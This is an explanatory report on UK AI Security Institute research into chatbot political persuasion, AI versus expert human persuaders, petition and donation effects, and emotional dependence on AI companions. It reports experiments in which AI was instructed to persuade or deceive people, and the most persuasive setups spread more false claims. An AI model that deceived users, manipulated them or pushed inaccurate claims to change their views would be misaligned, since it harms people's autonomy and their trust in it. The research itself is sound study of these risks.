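# Research on AI persuasion and emotional dependence at the UK AI Security Institute

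## Who studies AI's effects on people at the AI Security Institute, and how?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI tests leading AI models before and after release. As of November 2026, it reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

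Much of that work concerns cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI systems that might escape human control. AISI also employs social scientists who study how conversations with AI affect people. They have run experiments on whether chatbots shift political opinions, whether AI can out-persuade skilled humans, and whether people grow dependent on AI companions. In a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Anna Gausen said that nearly 100,000 people had taken part so far.

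### Three overlapping names

AISI has used three names for this work, and they are easy to confuse.

Societal Impacts is the oldest of the groups. In February 2024, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as Research Director to lead its "societal impacts work". Human Influence was the next to appear publicly. The earliest post under that heading on the AI Security Institute blog, from September 2024, is about whether people want AI to be more human-like.

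Societal Resilience followed in 2025. The AI Security Institute's April 2025 job advert, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, described a team under "the Societal Impacts Research Director", Summerfield, so Societal Impacts was then the wider area and Societal Resilience a team within it. A month later, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* called Societal Resilience a new activity for 2025 and gave it a separate remit from Human Influence. Societal Resilience would track what happens as businesses, public bodies and households take up AI, while Human Influence would study how AI systems manipulate, persuade, deceive or subtly steer individual users.

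AISI's team names changed again in 2026. Its *Research Engineer* advert of June 2026 was for a "Societal Impacts team" that studied crime, loss of trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or secrets). Six months earlier, its *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* advert gave nearly the same list for Societal Resilience, with overreliance on AI as the one extra item. This looks like one group under a new name, although neither advert mentions a change and AISI still listed Societal Resilience as a research area in November 2026. Human Influence stayed separate. AISI's *Research Assistant* advert from mid-2026 lists Human Influence's topics as including persuasion, deception, advice-giving, human–AI relationships and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

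It is unclear whether Summerfield leads all of this work. In November 2026 he was still one of AISI's two research directors, alongside Pawan Mudigonda, formerly of Google DeepMind. But a deputy director, Konstantin Sietzy, leads the unit that evaluates frontier models (the most capable of the day) and develops mitigations for their societal impacts, according to his AIDAQ speaker biography. AISI named no head of Human Influence in its 2026 advert. Gausen spoke of "my team" in her talk, which could mean that she leads it or only belongs to it.

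### The researchers

Summerfield runs the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and is senior author of most of the studies that follow. Two doctoral researchers led the best-known ones. Kobi Hackenburg, a computational social scientist, leads AISI's persuasion research while finishing an Oxford PhD and is a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, according to Falling Walls' 2026 interview *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*. Hannah Rose Kirk led the trial on relationships with AI. As of June 2026, she was an AISI research scientist and a fourth-year doctoral student in social data science, according to the Oxford Internet Institute profile *Hannah Kirk*. Before entering the field, she studied economics at Cambridge and did a master's degree at Peking University, she says in Oxford Sparks' *Hannah Rose Kirk*.

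Anna Gausen studied how social media recommender algorithms spread misinformation and polarise users while she was a PhD candidate at Imperial College London, according to her Safe and Trusted AI profile from that time. Lennart Luettgau contributed, with Summerfield, Kirk and Hackenburg, to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its first public summary of its test results.

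### What Societal Resilience works on

In mid-2025 the team set out its plans in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*. It would take up a risk only if current or near-term AI could cause serious harm that way, and only if the team could realistically track and reduce that harm. Four priorities met the test:

- Critical overreliance, where operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications come to depend on AI for decisions, so that its errors cause accidents or widespread failures.
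- Emotional dependence on AI systems with human-like features, including companion apps, with particular concern for young and vulnerable people.
- Fraud and crime, which AI makes cheaper to commit and more convincing.
- Financial system instability, where many AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) react to one another in the same markets and amplify swings.

Emotional dependence is where the remits overlap most, since Human Influence ran the main experiment on it.

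The team planned four kinds of work: mapping where people use AI, measuring who is most vulnerable, building systems to monitor risks over time, and testing possible remedies. An analysis in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* illustrates the mapping. AISI staff examined more than 1,000 public software connectors that let AI systems use financial tools, and sorted them into five levels by how much each lets an AI do alone. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let AI carry out transactions such as moving assets, rather than only read and analyse data. The staff worked from public listings and did not check whether the connectors did what their publishers claimed, so the analysis is much stronger evidence of what developers are building than of how much money AI agents move.

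AISI also pays outside researchers to work on these problems. Its first such programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened in October 2024 and had 20 recipients. The £5 million Challenge Fund followed in 2025. A July 2025 notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), offered between £50,000 and £200,000. The fund received more than a hundred applications in its first three months, according to AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

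AISI gave a grant to the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin for a study of companion apps. The university's announcement, *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025), names AISI as the funder but doesn't specify the programme. Maribeth Rauh leads the project, which examines whether the apps use deceptive interface design, how their conversations escalate engagement and foster dependency, and what they do with users' data. This complements AISI's own experiments, because a trial can show what happens to people who talk to a companion for a month but not how a company designed its app to keep them using it.

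### What the Trends Report left out

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on societal impacts that covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and critical infrastructure. Critics complained that it left out job losses and environmental harm. The AI Security Institute explains in the chapter that it looks for impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" rather than "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

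That is a better reason for leaving out energy and water use than for leaving out job losses. The energy and water that data centres use depend heavily on how many people run AI and on what hardware, and only loosely on what a given model can do. But whether a firm can replace a worker depends a great deal on which tasks a model can perform. AISI's May 2025 agenda reflects this by listing labour-market change among the large-scale risks it intended to model. In February 2026, AISI and the government's Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of how far AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks, though such a study does not show who loses a job.

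### What counts as influence

Gausen defines human influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. The definition is deliberately based on outcomes, and it covers both a chatbot that talks a smoker into quitting and one that talks them into a scam.

She divides the underlying capability into three abilities. Deception is deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Persuasion is directly convincing users to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking is producing responses that encourage the user to treat the AI as a social partner, for example by mirroring the user's emotions. In practice these overlap, since an AI system might lie to persuade someone, or use what it has learned through months of friendly conversation to tailor an argument to them.

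Persuasion also differs from manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, written by Helen King (2026) for Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, and manipulation as exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. AISI's persuasion measure records how much people's views changed, so finding out what changed them, and whether it was manipulation, takes a separate analysis of the conversations.

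Deception has had less public attention than the other two, but AISI has tested it at scale. Its May 2025 agenda describes a chat game in which a "detective" has to work out another player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive, and either player can be an AI. Gausen later reported results from similar games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to keep information from any partner that was an AI. The AI systems were still better than humans at extracting it.

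### Why the team prefers trials with people

Gausen lists five ways to measure influence, from the simplest and cheapest to the most demanding:

1. Refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model complies when someone asks it to influence a user in unacceptable ways.
2. Automated conversations over several turns between the model and a simulated user.
3. Red teaming, in which experts try to provoke the bad behaviour.
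4. Monitoring of usage data, such as chat logs from systems already in public use.
5. Randomised controlled trials with human participants.

Most evaluators rely on the first two, because they can easily rerun them on every new model. That is enough for some purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Human Influence team itself released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. The benchmark concerns only what the model says, so it doesn't need to measure human reactions.

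Gausen sees persuasion as different because studying the model's words alone isn't enough. An automated test can show that a model produces persuasive-looking arguments, but whether they work depends on who reads them, what that person already believed, the setting, and how long the exposure lasts. A simulated user can stand in for a person only if its stated views change the way people's do, and how people's views change is what the researchers are trying to find out.

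The Google DeepMind research gives this some independent support. King reports nine studies with more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India, in which researchers told a model to manipulate participants. Success in one domain did not predict success in another, and the model was least effective on health topics. The researchers separately measured how often the model tried manipulative tactics, which they could count from transcripts, and whether people's views or choices changed, which they could only learn from the people. This better evidence takes time and money to collect, and a trial may finish after developers have replaced the models it tested.

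### How the experiments work

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to different treatments. Some might talk to a persuasive chatbot while others, the control group, do not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start in age, politics, mood and everything else, including things the researchers didn't measure. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause. Without a control group, researchers could mistake the effect of a news story, or of answering the same question twice, for the effect of the AI.

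AISI's persuasion studies report their results in percentage points. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If the control group averages 50 and the people who talked to the chatbot average 58, the persuasive effect is 8 percentage points. This doesn't mean that 8 per cent of people changed their minds, since the same average could result from everyone's rating shifting a little or a few people's ratings shifting a lot.

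These studies need many participants because such effects are usually small, and the differences in effect between AI systems are smaller still. Halving the statistical uncertainty in an average takes about four times as many participants. Hackenburg told Falling Walls that detecting differences between AI systems requires far larger samples than experiments normally use.

The researchers preregister their studies, which means they publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a pattern noticed later. This guards against a risk of large datasets, where a team with dozens of models and hundreds of political issues could keep analysing the results in different ways until it found something striking by chance.

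The last idea, post-training, comes from AI research. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing. Developers then train it further to shape how it behaves, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people rate highly. This second stage is post-training, and AISI's researchers can do it themselves with models whose developers have released the internal parameters. They can train two copies of the same model differently, randomly assign participants to them, and trace any difference in persuasion to the training. Researchers who test only finished commercial chatbots cannot isolate the effect of training in this way, because those products differ in too many ways at once.

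## What makes a chatbot politically persuasive, and does it stay accurate?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, AISI's largest persuasion study, compared how much a chatbot's size, its training, what it knows about the user, and the kind of argument it makes affect its persuasive power. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They posted a preprint in July 2025 and published the study in *Science* that December.

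All 19 models the researchers tested are now out of date, so the individual scores are mostly of historical interest. The comparisons between conditions and the mechanism proposed to explain them matter more.

### The experiments

The researchers recruited 42,357 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Many joined more than one of the three experiments, which is why the researchers report a total of 76,977 participants.

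Each participant rated their agreement with a political stance and explained their view in writing. The 707 stances covered subjects such as immigration, housing and healthcare, and were balanced between left- and right-leaning positions. Participants in the treatment groups then talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated their agreement again at the end. Conversations lasted 2 to 10 turns. Participants were paid even if they stopped after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

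The study randomly varied which model a person talked to, whether the model had extra training in persuasion, whether it received information about the person, and which of eight strategies it used. In the average condition, the persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by the AI instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.60 points more. The researchers report these gains as 41 and 52 per cent, although 2.94 is about 48 per cent of 6.1.

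The researchers questioned participants from the first experiment again a month later. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. But conversation had lost almost all its advantage over a written message, as its effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 and the message's from 6.1 to 3.0. Conversation is clearly more persuasive at first, but this experiment gives little reason to think the advantage lasts.

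### Model size and post-training

Researchers usually measure a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in its initial training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). A hundredfold increase would add only 3.19 points, so each further gain requires far more compute than the last.

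Post-training can matter more than model size. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues treat them as the same size, differing only in post-training, and the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive. It also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so the comparison relies on outside estimates. Outsiders also can't tell what OpenAI changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show which part of post-training made the difference.

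The researchers therefore tried their own persuasion training. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's possible replies. It worked in three steps:

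1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations between participants and GPT-4o, along with how far each participant's opinion moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be.
3. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

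Using a reward model to choose among drafts increased the persuasive effect of open models, whose parameters are public, by 2.32 points on average. The smallest open model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Its persuasive effect rose from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

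Fine-tuning alone took the small Llama model only to 6.7 points. It caught up with GPT-4o when a specially trained copy of GPT-4o chose its replies. These results qualify Hackenburg's claim, in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones. A propagandist who wanted to avoid the big AI companies would need an open model to score the replies, which the researchers did not try, and thousands of conversations in which changes of opinion had been measured. That would still be far cheaper than building a frontier model.

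### Personalisation and rhetoric

A common fear about AI persuasion is microtargeting, where a campaign tailors its message to what it knows about each voter. The researchers tested such tailoring in three ways. They put the participant's initial rating and written explanation into the chatbot's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations accompanied by personal details, and gave such details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, party and ideology.

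Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never as much as 1 point. This is good evidence that a profile of this kind adds little to a single conversation. But even a chatbot without a profile could respond to what the person typed, so the result doesn't show that tailoring is useless. The experiments also didn't test a chatbot that had talked with the same person for months.

The choice of strategy made a bigger difference. Across the experiments, telling models to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for telling them only to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

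| Strategy | Instruction to the chatbot | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with basic instruction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present plenty of facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Mega | Use any or none of the other strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | Use techniques from UK parliamentary debates | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | 6.9 | −0.8 |
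| Norms | Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the person's core values | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Deep canvassing was the least persuasive strategy tested, although human canvassers have used it successfully. Hackenburg and colleagues warn against concluding that such methods don't work in general. People may see an AI as less empathetic than a human, which would make it less effective at any strategy that depends on listening or personal experience.

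### Do more claims make a chatbot more persuasive?

The researchers attribute these results to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the transcripts. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect relationship). Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The other factors fit the same pattern. The reward model increased the number of claims that the open models made, but had much less effect on both claims and persuasion in the commercial models. The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44 per cent of the differences in persuasion between conditions.

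The correlation is uncertain, partly because it is based on only eight strategies. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect.

A deeper problem is that the researchers randomised the chatbot's instructions, not the number of claims it made. A chatbot told to use evidence may also write longer replies, organise them better or sound more confident, and any of these could explain some of its persuasiveness. To isolate the effect of the claims, an experimenter would have to vary their number and hold everything else fixed.

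The number of claims also doesn't explain some of the differences in persuasion. In the third experiment, chatbots using the norms strategy made almost three times as many claims as those with the basic instruction, but were slightly less persuasive. Grok-3 made about 35 claims per conversation when given the information instruction, while GPT-4.5 made 22, but Grok-3's persuasive effect was smaller, at 11.8 points compared with 15.5.

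Persuasion may depend on how much people feel they have learned. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot", and these ratings correlated more closely with persuasion than the number of claims did, at 0.90 (interval 0.55 to 1.00). This explanation also fits the Grok-3 result, since participants rated GPT-4.5 as slightly more informative even though it made fewer claims. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind may assume they learned something. Claim density is therefore the best-supported explanation in the study, but not an established cause. Researchers have since tested it on newer models.

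### What happens to accuracy

The researchers checked the claims using a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. It scored each claim from 0 to 100, and they counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On the sample that the professional fact-checkers also scored, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84.

By this measure, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive conditions. The March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were 62 per cent accurate with the information instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. This version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning, which barely increased persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points.

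These comparisons are more reliable than the accuracy rates. GPT-4.5 with the information instruction scored 56 per cent in the second experiment and 72 per cent in the third. The August 2024 GPT-4o also improved, from 73 to 84 per cent. Both experiments used the same set of issues, so something else about the conversations or the checking must have changed. That change doesn't affect comparisons between conditions in the same experiment.

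The researchers also estimated what a campaigner could achieve by combining every persuasion method. They used machine learning to predict which conditions would persuade most, then measured the effect in the top 500 conversations. It was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who had disagreed with the stance at the start.

In the maximum-persuasion conversations, chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0 per cent were inaccurate, or nearly seven false claims per conversation. In the average condition, they made 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 per cent were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. A person in a maximum-persuasion conversation would therefore hear roughly seven times as many false claims in a few minutes, and more than three times as many accurate ones.

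The evidence suggests that false claims do not make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make information up, it persuaded slightly less than the same model with the ordinary information instruction, though the difference could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more informative analysis compared all conditions and found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. For example, more than half of Grok-3's claims under the information instruction were inaccurate, yet it persuaded less than GPT-4.5.

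AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, published alongside the *Science* version, suggests that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of reliable facts and start to use weaker material. If so, the falsehoods are a side effect of making so many claims, and a developer might be able to remove many falsehoods without making the chatbot much less persuasive.

### When the chatbot only answers questions

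People who ask a chatbot about politics are usually looking for information, and the chatbot has no instructions to change their minds. AISI studied this ordinary use separately. Its September 2025 post, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, summarises the results, and *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports them in full.

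Researchers first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 per cent had asked one about current affairs or politics, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, which is the source of AISI's figure of one in eight. This is a generous measure of electoral use, because the question covered any UK political issue over the previous four weeks. When asked directly where they got their political information, only 9 per cent named AI chatbots.

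The researchers then ran a trial in which 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements on climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated all the statements again. The two topics they did not research served as a comparison.

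People became better informed whichever tool they used for research. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, though by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. Chatbot users also finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the others.

The paper's title overstates this result. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the benefit of researching a topic was 0.26. The difference in benefit between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided before the analysis to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible. To show that the tools were equally good, the whole interval would have to fit between −0.05 and 0.05, but it is more than twice as wide as that range. Chatbots could plausibly be a third less effective than search, or 50% more effective. The trial does make it unlikely that these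 chatbots left people worse informed than before.

In further trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to people's beliefs compared with ordinary GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects from chatbots instructed to persuade, but their trials measured something different. Luettgau and colleagues mainly measured belief in factual statements, and their persuasive chatbot argued for a side picked at random. If it pushed some people towards a statement and others away from it, the two effects would tend to cancel out in the average. The result is reassuring about factual knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether the chatbot changed anyone's opinion.

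Luettgau and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only a few models, none known for strong political bias, and that the chatbots could not search the web as newer ones do. Search engines have also changed, and many now put an AI-written summary above their results.

Chatbots also still make mistakes about current events. *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg study published in May 2026 found all four chatbots unreliable on news, including election news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of its tests in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Those tests concern news, where facts are recent and sources may conflict. Participants in AISI's trial researched long-running policy questions, on which chatbots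 have had far more reliable material to learn from.

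## Can AI out-persuade skilled people, and does that matter outside experiments?

AISI's 2025 study compared chatbots with one another, so it couldn't show whether a skilled person would have done as well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Its four preregistered experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people to be persuaded and 295 human persuaders.

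AI beat every group of humans. It is less clear why, or how much the advantage would be worth to a real campaign.

### The contest

The first three experiments measured changes in opinion much as the 2025 study had, but on only ten UK policy stances. A platform randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI, and nobody told them which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political.

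The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. They all used the information strategy, which had worked best in 2025.

| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Representative sample of UK Prolific workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top 10 per cent of 1,154 entrants | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
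| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Recruits from a UK fundraising firm | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. The tournament ran for four rounds over three weeks. The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which stances everyone would argue. They had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of around £8 per conversation that depended on how they compared with AI.

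No individual in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI average of 13.9 points, and the highest estimate for any person was 9.9. Each person held only a modest number of conversations, so the statistical model pulled individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide someone exceptionally persuasive. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

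AI's lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the stance. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the 75th. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, so this doesn't necessarily mean that AI is especially good at persuading opponents.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The second experiment tested two ways of closing the gap. First, the researchers coached 43 of the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much they had persuaded the other person in each of their earlier conversations. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there.

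After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. The restricted AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages short. Models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's word target daily to bring its average close to the debaters'. The AI's final average was 55 words.

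This eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

### Better arguments, or just more of them?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI is more persuasive than humans because it supplies more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

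Accuracy seemed to matter little to persuasion, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with it. Participants were also bad at telling the two apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

This is stronger evidence that claim density matters than the 2025 study provided, because the researchers reduced the AI's output and saw its advantage disappear. But they reduced message length, speed and the number of claims at the same time. A 300-word message also has room to develop an argument or deal with an objection, so the effect of making more claims is hard to separate from the effect of making better arguments. Participants rated the AI's arguments as weaker when it was restricted, by about 12 points out of 100.

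The claim counts don't fit perfectly either. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation, while the reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only four or five. If claims were all that mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive, but the two were equally persuasive. The debaters may have been slightly better persuaders for a given number of claims, although the researchers' estimate of that advantage, 1.4 points, could be due to chance.

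Another possible explanation is that people argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to a language model, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

Participants in AISI's experiments didn't know what they were talking to, but a long reply that arrives instantly is a strong clue that it came from an AI. The restrictions raised the AI's human-likeness rating by 7.5 points. The restricted AI might have become less persuasive partly because people began to treat it as a person and argue with it. To check this, researchers could keep the messages the same and vary only what participants believe about their partner.

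On current evidence, AI's advantage seems to come more from the volume of text it produces than from superior skill. When slowed to human speed, it matched coached champions but didn't beat them. This distinction hardly matters to people deploying AI, since they have no reason to slow it down, but it matters more for how humans could respond. The experiment's platform blocked copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply, so a campaign worker who could paste in prepared answers might close some of the gap.

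### From opinions to actions

Most AISI persuasion experiments measure what people say they think. Campaigns usually want people to do something.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

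A conversation with a persuasive AI increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from their study bonus.

The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate relationship is still possible. The eight strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

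In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points. Telling the model it could choose among all the techniques increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising supporters are different tasks. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who didn't already support the petition, but mostly gained signatures from people who did. A chatbot could therefore help a campaign a lot without changing anyone's mind. Ranking models or strategies by their effect on opinions may also be a poor guide to which would get people to act.

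The fourth experiment in the expert study applied this lesson. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, rather than facts about the issue in general.

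AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the roughly three-to-one ratio is uncertain. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that we may learn little about real donations from gifts of a fraction of a pound. AppcoUK's record supports this. It had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, and persuading someone to give that much of their own money differs from persuading them to share a bonus they have just received.

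### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated their views again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

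In the 2025 study, more than a third of the effect remained after a month, compared with about a seventh after most of a year in this one. The studies used different models and issues, so their results don't form a single curve, but both suggest that the effect of a one-off conversation fades quickly.

The effect on donations was no longer detectable for either AI or the canvassers about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice.

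Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain by participants just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but a much weaker one about the 11 points that disappeared, which could have been real changes of opinion that faded, or partly politeness. The team didn't preregister this follow-up and hasn't tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

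### Why hasn't AI persuasion transformed politics?

Several writers accept the experimental results but doubt that they carry over to ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. AISI pays people to have a conversation, while a campaign has to get their attention first. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is useful but far smaller than the fall in the cost of producing the text.

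*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks for signs that AI persuasion affected the November 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it from Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, one might expect Republicans to have outperformed their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

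This is weak evidence about what AISI measured, because viewers can't talk to an AI-generated advertisement. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons.

Campaign chatbots are a closer test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using them to text voters, sometimes to learn what they care about and sometimes to change their minds. One user was Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting industry expect the technology to revolutionise campaigning, while others think campaign texts are annoying whoever writes them.

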